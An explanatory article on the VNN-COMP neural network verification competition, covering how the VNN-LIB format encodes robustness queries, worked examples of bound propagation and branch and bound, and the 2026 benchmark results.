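# What VNN-COMP Asks Neural Network Verifiers to Prove, and What the VNN-LIB Format Can Express

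## What a verification query is and how VNN-LIB 1.0 writes it

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. The set is usually infinite, because quantities such as speed or pixel brightness vary continuously, so testing can cover only some of its inputs. Much of the demand for such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change so small that a person may not notice it, but on which the network gives a very different output. A program that attempts these proofs is called a verifier.

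VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists a 2019 workshop as its forerunner. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 edition as a friendly event without a winner. Eight teams ran their own tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could compare the results fairly. In 2021 the organisers adopted two file formats, ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties, and ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Twelve teams took part that year, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*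 (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021).

The seventh VNN-COMP took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools from eleven teams and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks. An instance is one network, one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances from one proposer. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks in spring, and the tool teams vote on which go into the regular track and which into the extended track. In July the teams submit their tools, with scripts that install and start them automatically. The organisers then run the tools, award points for correct answers and deduct many more for wrong ones. Proposers can enter only what the VNN-LIB format can express, which limits what the competition measures.

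### The network as a function

A verifier takes a trained network with fixed weights, so the network is a mathematical function from n input numbers to m output numbers. A classifier for handwritten digits might have n = 784, one number for each pixel of a small greyscale image, and m = 10, one score for each digit. Its decision is the digit with the highest score. The proof does not depend on the training method or data.

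The competition stores this function as an Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) file. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes ONNX as an open-source format for moving trained models between software frameworks. The file holds the weights and the sequence of operations that turn inputs into outputs: matrix multiplications, additions, and a nonlinear operation between them. In most of the competition's networks, the nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise.

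Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x0 and x1, and two outputs, y0 and y1:

```
y0 = ReLU(x0 - x1)
y1 = 0.1 + ReLU(x0 + x1 - 1)
```

The outputs y0 and y1 are scores for class 0 and class 1. At the point (0.6, 0.2), the difference x0 − x1 is 0.4, so y0 = 0.4. The sum x0 + x1 is 0.8, which makes the other ReLU's input negative, so its output is 0 and y1 = 0.1. The network therefore puts the point in class 0 by a margin of 0.3.

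### From a property to a query

A property of a network has two halves. The precondition picks out the inputs that the claim covers, and the postcondition states what the outputs must satisfy on all of them. Brix and colleagues write φ for the precondition, ψ for the postcondition and N for the network, and the property then reads:

```
for every x:  if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ
```

For the small network, φ might be "each input is within 0.1 of its value at the point (0.6, 0.2)" and ψ might be "y0 is greater than y1". The property to prove is then that no change of up to 0.1 in either input moves the point out of class 0.

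This is a claim about every input in a region, and verifiers do not work on it in that form. They look for a single case. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the documentation of a tool that translates high-level specifications for verifiers, describes the verifier's job as finding one input that meets a whole set of constraints at the same time. So the competition takes the property and writes down its exception:

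```
there is an x such that  x satisfies φ  and  N(x) does not satisfy ψ
```

A verification query is a network together with constraints, and the question of whether some input satisfies all of them. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable ("sat"), and the input is a counterexample to the property. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat"), and the property holds on the entire input region, which is the result a designer hopes for. Bak and colleagues put this convention into the 2021 rules, and Ladner and colleagues repeat it for 2026.

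A query file describes a violation of the property because a solver can answer sat after finding a single point that meets the constraints. Suppose the file instead stated the property itself, with the constraints "both inputs within 0.2 of (0.6, 0.2)" and "y0 greater than y1". A solver could correctly answer sat with the point (0.6, 0.2) as its witness, but this would show only that one input in the region satisfies the property. Proving the property for every input in the region requires showing that no input violates it.

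Papers differ on whether the output constraint describes safe or unsafe outputs. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate VNN-LIB with an adaptive cruise controller, a network that takes a car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration. Their constraints give the ranges of the three inputs and the *safe* range of the output, −3 to 1. (Their explanation of the formula gives −1 to 3, so one of the two has the wrong signs.) A competition file for the same rule would keep the input ranges but constrain the output to the unsafe values, below −3 or above 1.

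An unsat answer can also be correct without proving anything about the network. If a proposer mistakenly requires x0 to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.5, no input meets the constraints, so unsat is the correct answer for any network.

### The syntax of version 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 is a small subset of SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. An SMT solver decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula with arithmetic in it true. Ladner and colleagues say the format's simplicity made it easy for each team to write its own reader.

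An ordinary SMT-LIB file is self-contained, so a query about the small network would have to spell out both ReLU formulas. A VNN-LIB file contains no weights and no formula for the network, so the verifier also reads the ONNX file, which defines how the outputs depend on the inputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, call this separation deliberate because it lets a verifier work on the model file that a company would actually deploy, instead of the translated copy that a self-contained query would need.

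The whole query for the small network, with a radius of 0.1 around (0.6, 0.2), looks like this:

```
; inputs and outputs
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; input region: both inputs within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.2)
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))

; violation: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
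(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

A semicolon starts a comment. Each `declare-const` line introduces a number whose name identifies it as a network input (X_0 or X_1) or output (Y_0 or Y_1), numbered from zero. Each `assert` line adds a constraint, and a counterexample must satisfy all of them. The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so `(<= X_0 0.7)` means that X_0 is at most 0.7. The four input constraints form a box, an input region in which each input has its own lower and upper bound.

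The last line is the negated postcondition. The negation of "y0 is greater than y1" is "y0 is at most y1", so a tie counts as a violation. This matches the definition in Brix and colleagues, which requires the correct class to score strictly higher than every other.

The naming rule gets more awkward when the input has rows and columns, as an image does. Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations. The matrix notation gives the position in each dimension, so X_1-2 is the element in row 1 and column 2. The unrolled notation puts the elements in one long list and numbers them consecutively. Demarchi and colleagues say this numbering goes row by row, but in their formula the first index changes fastest, which numbers an image column by column. With two rows and three columns, the element in row 1 and column 0 is number 3 under their description and number 1 under their formula. They recommend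 the matrix notation as clearer.

Many properties need alternatives. With three classes, the decision for class 0 fails if class 1 catches up or if class 2 does, and the file joins the cases with `or`:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_0 Y_1))
  (and (<= Y_0 Y_2))))
```

The competition's files follow one pattern throughout: a disjunction of conjunctions, meaning a list of cases joined by "or", where each case is a list of constraints joined by "and". The same pattern works for the inputs. Take a second point, (0.9, 0.1), which the small network also puts in class 0, since y0 is 0.8 there and y1 is 0.1. One file can cover a box around each point:

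```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X_0 0.5) (<= X_0 0.7) (>= X_1 0.1) (<= X_1 0.3)
       (<= Y_0 Y_1))
  (and (>= X_0 0.8) (<= X_0 1.0) (>= X_1 0.0) (<= X_1 0.2)
       (<= Y_0 Y_1))))
```

This query is unsat only if neither box contains a violation. The introductory page *Verification of Neural Networks* reproduces a small query from the 2021 benchmarks that has the same structure but only one case: a single input lies between −1 and 1, and an output of at least 100 is a violation. The competition's CIFAR-100 colour images have 3,072 input values and 100 classes, so a robustness query for one of them needs 6,144 bounds on the inputs and 99 alternatives on the outputs, which is why scripts write these files.

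Some verifiers do not accept "or". According to Vehicle's documentation, a single property often has to be split into many queries for this reason. The property holds if every query is unsat and is refuted if any query is sat.

A verifier keeps little of a file's notation after reading it. According to *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, the manual for Vanderbilt University's verifier NNV, NNV reduces the file to a vector of lower bounds on the inputs, a vector of upper bounds, and a set of half-spaces for the outputs. A half-space is all the points on one side of a linear inequality.

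Version 1.0 has no formal grammar and cannot relate two networks to each other, among other gaps. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced its successor in December 2025. Version 1.0 is still in use, and all 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came with a version 1.0 file alongside the version 2.0 file.

### The small network at three radii

At radius 0.1, the box runs from 0.5 to 0.7 in x0 and from 0.1 to 0.3 in x1. The difference x0 − x1 is smallest at (0.5, 0.3), where it is 0.2, so y0 is at least 0.2 everywhere in the box. The sum x0 + x1 never exceeds 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the ReLU inside y1 always returns zero and y1 is exactly 0.1. No point in the box has y0 ≤ y1, so the query is unsat and the property is proven.

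For radius 0.2, only the four input constraints change:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.8))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))
```

This box contains the point (0.4, 0.4). At that point, x0 − x1 = 0, so y0 = 0, and x0 + x1 − 1 = −0.2, so y1 = 0.1. The network therefore predicts class 1, and the query is sat with (0.4, 0.4) as the counterexample.

The decision first fails between the two radii, at r = 0.15, so the property is true below 0.15 and false from 0.15 on. For a radius r, y0 is smallest at the corner (0.6 − r, 0.2 + r), where it equals 0.4 − 2r. At that corner x0 + x1 is always 0.8, so y1 is 0.1 for every r. The scores meet when 0.4 − 2r = 0.1, which gives r = 0.15 and the point (0.45, 0.35). The upper right part of the box, where x0 + x1 exceeds 1 and y1 begins to rise, does not fail earlier. There y0 − y1 is at least 0.9 − 2·x1, which stays positive until x1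 reaches 0.45, and that requires r = 0.25.

### How verifiers find the answer

Nobody can do this by hand for a network with millions of weights. Most entries in the competition start with a quick search for a counterexample, because finding one settles the query.

The crudest search tries random points. According to its manual, NNV starts with 100 random samples in the competition. In the small network at radius 0.16, the violations fill a triangle in one corner that takes up about 0.2 percent of the box, so 100 random points would miss it roughly four times out of five. Gradient methods do much better. They compute which small change to the input shrinks the margin y0 − y1 fastest and move that way. At (0.6, 0.2), lowering x0 and raising x1 both reduce y0, and neither affects y1. Making both changes in one step to the edge of the box gives (0.44, 0.36), a counterexample where y0 is 0.08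 and y1 is 0.1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the common version, takes many small steps and moves the point back into the box whenever a step leaves it.

At radius 0.14 the same step ends at (0.46, 0.34), where y0 is 0.12 and class 0 still wins, so the search has found no counterexample. Brix and colleagues stress that a failed search is inconclusive, since the property may be true or the search may have missed a counterexample.

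A proof requires a different method, and nearly all current verifiers build on bound propagation. The verifier starts from the input ranges and works through the network layer by layer, computing ranges guaranteed to contain every value that can occur. At radius 0.14, x0 lies between 0.46 and 0.74 and x1 between 0.06 and 0.34, so x0 − x1 and y0 both lie between 0.12 and 0.68. The argument x0 + x1 − 1 lies between −0.48 and 0.08, which puts y1 between 0.1 and 0.18. The lowest possible y0, 0.12, is below the highest possible y1, 0.18, so the ranges do not rule out a violation.

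Yet the property is true at this radius, since 0.14 is less than 0.15. The bounds were correct but too loose to prove it. The output y0 equals 0.12 only at x0 = 0.46, and y1 equals 0.18 only at x0 = 0.74. No single input produces both values, but separate ranges for the two outputs don't capture that. For this network, plain ranges prove the property only up to a radius of 0.125.

Stronger methods bound each neuron by a linear expression in the inputs, which preserves part of the dependence. The kinked ReLU inside y1 is the obstacle, and the standard remedy is to replace it with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range. At radius 0.14 that line is (x0 + x1 − 0.52)/7. The margin y0 − y1 is then at least

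```
(x0 - x1) - 0.1 - (x0 + x1 - 0.52)/7
```

and this expression is smallest at (0.46, 0.34), where it equals 0.12 − 0.1 − 0.04 = −0.02. Plain ranges gave −0.06 for the same quantity, and the true minimum is +0.02. The linear bound has closed half of the gap and is still on the wrong side of zero. It proves the property up to a radius of about 0.133.

Branch and bound can prove the property where the linear bound could not. It splits an undecided query into smaller cases, computes bounds for each, and splits any case that is still undecided. Here, splitting the box at x0 = 0.6 gives two halves. In the left half, x0 + x1 is at most 0.94, so y1 is exactly 0.1, and y0 is at least 0.12. In the right half, y0 is at least 0.6 − 0.34 = 0.26, and y1 is at most 0.18. Plain ranges are now enough to prove the property in each half, and therefore in the whole box.

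Splitting the input ranges works well for two inputs, or for the five inputs of an aircraft controller. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range just once would produce 2 to the power of 3,072 boxes, so verifiers for image networks tend to split on neurons instead. A ReLU returns either zero or its argument unchanged, and it is linear in each case. In the example, if the ReLU inside y1 returns zero, then y1 is 0.1 and y0 is at least 0.12. Otherwise, x0 + x1 is at least 1, which forces x0 up to at least 0.66, so y0 is at least 0.32 while y1 is at most 0.18. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

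Bak and colleagues reproduce the OVAL verifier team's summary of the design, which combines a rule for choosing the next split, a method for computing bounds, and a search for counterexamples that runs alongside. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, published by MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, works through the loop on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The program bounds a batch of boxes, searches the undecided ones for counterexamples, splits each remaining box in half and repeats, up to a fixed number of rounds. For one property, checked on 45 networks, it proves 4 cases, finds counterexamples in 39 and leaves 2 undecided.

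It is normal for a verifier to give up on an instance. A ReLU network with k neurons has up to 2 to the power of k combinations of neurons that are on and off, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Good bounds rule out most combinations without checking them individually, since many neurons stay on one side of zero over the whole box, but no method guarantees that enough combinations will be ruled out. Each instance therefore has a time limit, which the benchmark's proposer sets. In 2026 it was 20 seconds for a benchmark of sentence classifiers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. The rules cap the sum of the limits at six hours per benchmark, although the competition report's statistics show 11.5 and 15 hours for two benchmarks. A verifier that runs out of time or returns "unknown" scores zero for the instance.

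The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, runs a gradient search, then linear bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer. In the regular track it returned 1,007 sat and 544 unsat answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, returned 1,182 sat and 1,982 unsat. SuperSimple's search found about 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner, but its bounds, without splitting, proved just over a quarter as many properties. The comparison is loose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and on 17 benchmarks, while the winner ran on 24. But the gap is so much wider for unsat than for sat that hardware and coverage probably do not explain all of it.

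### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts.

Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. The ranges it computes contain every value that can occur, so if they exclude a violation, none exists. If they do not exclude one, the method cannot decide the query, as happened at radius 0.14. Given unlimited time, branch and bound can restore completeness for ReLU networks, because there are finitely many on-off combinations and each leaves a linear problem that a solver can decide exactly. Under a limit of 116 seconds, a complete verifier can still end with no answer, which earns the same points as no answer from an incomplete one.

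Some entries give up soundness to handle more problems. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box, samples it at many well-spread points and uses optimisation to estimate the lowest and highest outputs. If the estimated range excludes a violation, it reports unsat. The estimated range can only be too narrow, so it can miss a violation between the samples, and Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a mode for large networks that uses statistics from sampled runs and gives a guarantee only with a certain probability. DNNF, a 2021 entry, avoids the problem by only searching for counterexamples, so it can return sat but never unsat.

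A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat answer. Anyone can confirm a sat answer by running the network once on the counterexample. The organisers do this and reject any sat claim without a valid counterexample. An unsat answer in the competition comes with no comparable evidence, so readers have to trust that the program that produced it is sound.

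## Local robustness: the same decision for all nearby inputs

In the worked example, the small network kept the point (0.6, 0.2) in class 0 when each input changed by up to 0.1. This property is called local robustness, which means that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs close to a given input. An adversarial example is a counterexample to local robustness, and most of the competition's image benchmarks test local robustness in some form.

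### Definition and encoding

"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input. If a is the given point, with inputs a_1 to a_n, then x lies within radius ε of a when

```
max( |x_1 - a_1|, ..., |x_n - a_n| ) <= ε
```

This is the same as requiring each x_i to lie between a_i − ε and a_i + ε. The region is therefore a box centered at a with the same width in every dimension, and a VNN-LIB file needs only two bounds per input to describe it. Using straight-line distance instead would involve a sum of squares over all the inputs, which separate bounds on each input cannot express.

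Write N_j(x) for the score of class j, and c for the class of a. The network is locally robust at a with radius ε if

```
for every x:  if max |x_i - a_i| <= ε,
              then N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every class j other than c
```

Class c has to beat every rival, so a single rival that catches up breaks the property. The query looks for such a failure, and "every rival" becomes "some rival":

```
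there is an x with max |x_i - a_i| <= ε and
   ( N_0(x) >= N_c(x)  or  N_1(x) >= N_c(x)  or  ... )
```

The list includes every class except c. In the file it takes the same `or` form as in the earlier three-class example, so a photograph in class 3 of 10 needs nine alternatives, from `(<= Y_3 Y_0)` to `(<= Y_3 Y_9)`. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition rules prescribe this encoding. Joining the alternatives with "and" would be a serious mistake, because the file would then describe only inputs on which all nine other classes score at least as high as class 3. Such inputs are rare, so a verifier would usually answer unsat, correctly for that file, even though the network might still confuse class 3 with class 5 inside the box.

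### What one proof covers

An unsat answer covers every input in the box, but only for one image and one radius. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the network receives these values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A radius of 1/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by one step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the box contains up to 3 to the power of 3,072 storable images, a number with 1,466 digits. The box also contains values between the steps, which these files cannot store. A counterexample found there may no longer be one after it is rounded to a storable image.

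The proof covers only inputs inside the box, so each new photograph needs its own query. Brightening the whole picture by two steps moves it outside the box, although hardly anyone would see the difference. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel does too, because values along edges in the scene change by far more than one step.

The definition also does not require the decision to be correct. If a proposer sets c to the network's own decision, a verifier may prove that the network classifies a certain truck image and all similar images as a frog. A network that always gives class 0 the highest score is robust at every point but useless. If the proposer instead sets c to the dataset's label, any image that the network misclassifies is its own counterexample, so the query is sat at every radius. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks avoid both cases by using only images that the network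 classifies correctly (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*).

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. One of the 2026 networks classifies 83.54 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent at radius 2/255. Certified accuracy describes only the test set, and proving robustness for a new image requires running the verifier again.

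No useful classifier can be robust at every point. On a straight line from an input in class 0 to an input in class 1, the decision has to change somewhere, and at that place robustness fails for every radius. It is more useful to measure how far a given point is from the nearest change, which was 0.15 for the point (0.6, 0.2) in the worked example. In the competition, verifiers only have to decide whether robustness holds at a radius the proposer has fixed, usually the same one for many images. For Oval21, a 2022 benchmark, the proposers instead searched for a separate radius for each image, large enough to make the proof difficult.

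### Results in 2026

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner, did on each local robustness benchmark. Only two tools returned more accepted answers than α,β-CROWN on any of these benchmarks. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, had one more on TinyImageNet, and ACT, from the University of New South Wales, had more on ViT.

| Benchmark | Input region | Instances | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
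|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | every colour value ±1/255 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | every colour value ±1/255 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT | every colour value ±1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | one pixel up to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO | small changes to an image | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | radius 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CORA | a set of images around a test image | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
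| malbeware | not described by its proposers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | pixel ranges from camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| safeNLP | box around rephrased sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Challenging certified training | ±1/255, ±2/255 or ±8/255 | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the ViT, VGGNet16, YOLO and traffic sign benchmarks in the extended track. They moved to the regular track in 2026 because at least half of the teams voted for each of them.

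### Photographs at radius 1/255

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The networks are residual networks (ResNets), in which blocks of layers add their input to their output. The α,β-CROWN team trained them partly for provable bounds and partly against adversarial examples, with 95 or 99 percent of the weight on provable bounds. Training only for provable bounds gave networks that had low accuracy and were too easy to verify, and training only against adversarial examples gave networks that nobody could verify.

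Müller and colleagues give three figures for the medium-sized CIFAR-100 network. It classifies 54.57 percent of the test images correctly. For 40.42 percent, it is correct and a gradient attack with 20 restarts finds no counterexample. For 29.08 percent, plain linear bound propagation proves robustness. That leaves about 11 percent of the test images on which a quick attack and a quick proof both fail, and the proposers drew most of their instances from this group. The TinyImageNet network has lower figures throughout: 35.04, 21.85 and 13.51 percent. (The 2022 report lists 10.1 and 15.2 million weights for the two CIFAR-100 networks still in use, and the 2026 report 2.5 and 3.8 million. The ratio is four, so the older figures are probably sizes in megabytes, at four bytes per weight.)

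The 2026 version of CIFAR-100 has 100 images for each of the two networks and a limit of 100 seconds per instance. About 18 percent of the images have known counterexamples, which the proposers kept to catch unsound verifiers. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 158, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, 137. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but proved no instance robust. This was expected, because the proposers had removed the images that plain linear bounds can prove. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck settled 178 instances, α,β-CROWN 177, and the next tool, Bright, 140.

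The ViT benchmark uses two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, which involves multiplying quantities that all depend on the input. Fixing which neurons are on makes a ReLU network linear, but it does not make these products linear. The proposers deliberately made the two networks shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The comparison with CIFAR-100 is rough because the images and the selection differ, but the results show that a small network can still be hard to verify.

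ACT reported all 200 ViT instances as proven and received the full score for the benchmark. Nobody has shown any of these results to be wrong, but they are hard to believe because ACT settled only 49 instances on CIFAR-100 and the organisers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. An unsat answer loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the proposers had removed the images on which a strong attack found one, so the scoring was unlikely to expose a false proof. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are a safer estimate of what verifiers can do on this benchmark.

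### A large network, a detector and binary weights

VGGNet16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, is the largest network in this group, with 138 million weights. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark to push verifiers towards larger networks. Some of his 18 instances allow changes to only one randomly chosen pixel, while others allow changes to more of the image, up to all 150,528 values (224 by 224 positions in three colours). A pixel that must stay fixed has equal upper and lower bounds.

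α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. No other tool settled any. This looks better than the CIFAR-100 result, on networks with at most 3.8 million weights, but the number of inputs that can change probably matters more than the number of weights. If only one pixel varies, many neurons stay on the same side of zero over the whole region, and the verifier can treat them as linear. The time limits were also much longer, about 20 minutes per instance on average.

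YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in an image and draw bounding boxes around them. The competition uses a reduced YOLOv2, which divides a 52 by 52 pixel image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five bounding boxes per cell, 845 in all. Since there is no single winning class to preserve, the proposers, again the α,β-CROWN team, require that for every allowed change to the image, at least one bounding box still detects the object with confidence above a threshold.

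A classifier fails if any other class scores at least as high as the right one, whereas the detector fails only if every bounding box misses the object. Each bounding box can miss in several ways, because its confidence may drop or another class may overtake the right one. The violation is thus an "and" over bounding boxes with an "or" inside each, while the competition's files list cases joined by "or" with an "and" inside each. The violation can be converted to that form, but the number of cases multiplies with each bounding box, so three bounding boxes with 20 ways to fail each give 8,000 cases.

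The requirement is also weak because it places no limit on false detections elsewhere in the image, so a network could pass even if it detected a second object that isn't there. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and no tool found a counterexample. The 2022 benchmark Carvana UNet similarly tolerated some errors from a network that marks the area of a car in a photograph. Its property held as long as more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels, about 90 percent, remained correct.

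The traffic sign networks are binarised, meaning that most of their weights are +1 or −1 and their neurons apply a sign function instead of the ReLU. This makes them small and fast enough for a car's computer, but it also makes the standard methods ineffective. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient can't guide a search. It also jumps at zero, so if a neuron's input range includes zero, simple bounds only show that its output is between −1 and 1.

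Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara built 45 instances from three networks, three images per network and five radii. No tool proved any of them. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. The 36 results are not fully independent, because the five boxes around each image are nested, so a counterexample at radius 1 refutes the property at all five radii. At most nine images are involved, and for most of them a small change was enough to produce a counterexample.

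Counterexamples also make up most of the answers on the CORA benchmark, which comes from the Technical University of Munich team behind the verifier of the same name. To encourage fast proofs, the team set a budget that works out at 30 seconds per instance. It trained one architecture on three image collections, using ordinary training and two methods meant to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 152 of the 180 instances, and 127 of these answers were counterexamples. The benchmark score combines the three training methods, so it does not show how much the special training helped.

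Ladner and colleagues list malbeware as a malware classification benchmark with about 4,000 inputs. They had no description from its proposers, so its classification here as a local robustness benchmark is an inference. α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances, and SuperSimple solved 149.

### Boxes that do not surround a single image

Changing every pixel independently by one step is convenient for a verifier, but cameras and writers do not produce changes like that. The MetaRoom and safeNLP benchmarks instead use boxes computed to contain the results of realistic changes.

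MetaRoom concerns indoor robots that assign objects one of 20 labels. Hanjiang Hu of Carnegie Mellon University and his co-proposers start with a dense three-dimensional point cloud of a room, from which they can compute the picture a camera would take from any position. They move the camera slightly along one axis or turn it slightly around another, and record the lowest and highest value that each of the 5,376 pixel values reaches during the movement. These ranges, which can differ in width from pixel to pixel, form the input region.

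The movements are tiny. The proposers' examples are 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, each of the image's 56 columns covers about one degree, more than 4,000 times that rotation. A proof at this radius doesn't cover the much larger movement of a robot driving over a doorstep.

The box also contains far more pictures than the camera can produce. Suppose a bright edge moves across two neighbouring pixels as the camera turns, so that the first goes from 0.2 to 0.8 while the second goes from 0.8 to 0.2. The possible pictures lie on a line between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), but the box is the whole square from 0.2 to 0.8 in both directions. It includes the corner (0.8, 0.8), where both pixels are bright at once, which no camera position produces. With thousands of pixels, the real pictures still form a single curve through the box, because only one number,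 the camera's position or angle, varies.

If the query is unsat, the network is right on every point in the box, and therefore on every real picture in it. If it is sat, the counterexample may be a picture that no camera could take, so the network may still be right on every real one. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each proved 93 of the 100 instances and refuted six. For those six, it would be easy to compute the pictures at many camera positions and run the network on each, since only one number varies.

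safeNLP applies the same idea to language. It comes from Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Tanvi Dinkar, who were looking for text benchmarks with a bearing on safety. One of their two datasets contains questions in which a user asks whether the other party is a robot, which a chatbot should recognise so that it can answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries, where a chatbot might give harmful advice.

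Words have no pixel values to shift, so the proposers use Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers. They take a sentence from the class that the network should recognise and generate variants by changing letters, replacing words or having a second language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. They then embed the variants and find the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. The network to verify is a small classifier with 128 ReLU neurons that takes an embedding as input. The property is that it puts every point in the box into the right class.

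Only the lowest and highest variants in each of the 30 dimensions matter, so at most 60 embeddings determine the box. It can have more than a billion corners, and most of its points probably correspond to no sentence. A few might correspond to a sentence that should get a different answer. For example, "Are you a robot?" and "Are you into robots?" are worded similarly, and if the embedding of the second falls into the box around the first, the network can satisfy the property only by misclassifying the second.

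A user may also phrase the question in a way that neither the letter changes nor Vicuna produced, and the embedding of that phrasing may lie outside the box. The verified network does not include Sentence-BERT, which turns the question into an embedding, so the proof cannot show that the embedding preserves the question's meaning.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. So the classifiers failed on 61 percent of the boxes, although the proposers had trained them on these boxes to resist attack. SuperSimple's quick gradient search found 662 counterexamples as well, so the failures were easy to find. Each of these counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers, and the benchmark offers no way to turn it back into a sentence that somebody might type. The 418 proofs are more informative, since they cover all the variants that the proposers generated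 for those sentences.

Other proposers avoid oversized boxes by having a generative network produce the changed images and bounding its few control inputs.

### Sixty instances from 60,000 attempted proofs

The challenging-certified-training benchmark uses ordinary L-infinity boxes around images. Konstantin Kaulen proposed it in 2026 after finding that verifiers could not keep up with better training methods. It has six convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), all trained to be provably robust. There are two networks, one wider than the other, for each of three settings: CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, and TinyImageNet at radius 1/255.

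For each of six networks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, just under 5 percent. Run one after another, these timeouts alone would take nearly 35 days. The timeout rate depended heavily on the network, at 1.3 percent for the CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 and 14.33 percent for the wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

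Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At radius 2/255, the narrower CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent and the wider one 60.28 percent, but 6.58 percent of images are undecided for the narrower network and 14.33 percent for the wider one. If all the undecided images are robust, the true figures are 72.62 and 74.61 percent, and the wider network is more robust.

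Kaulen then sorted the images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. From each network he drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. That made ten instances per network and 60 in all, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had not solved within 1,000 seconds.

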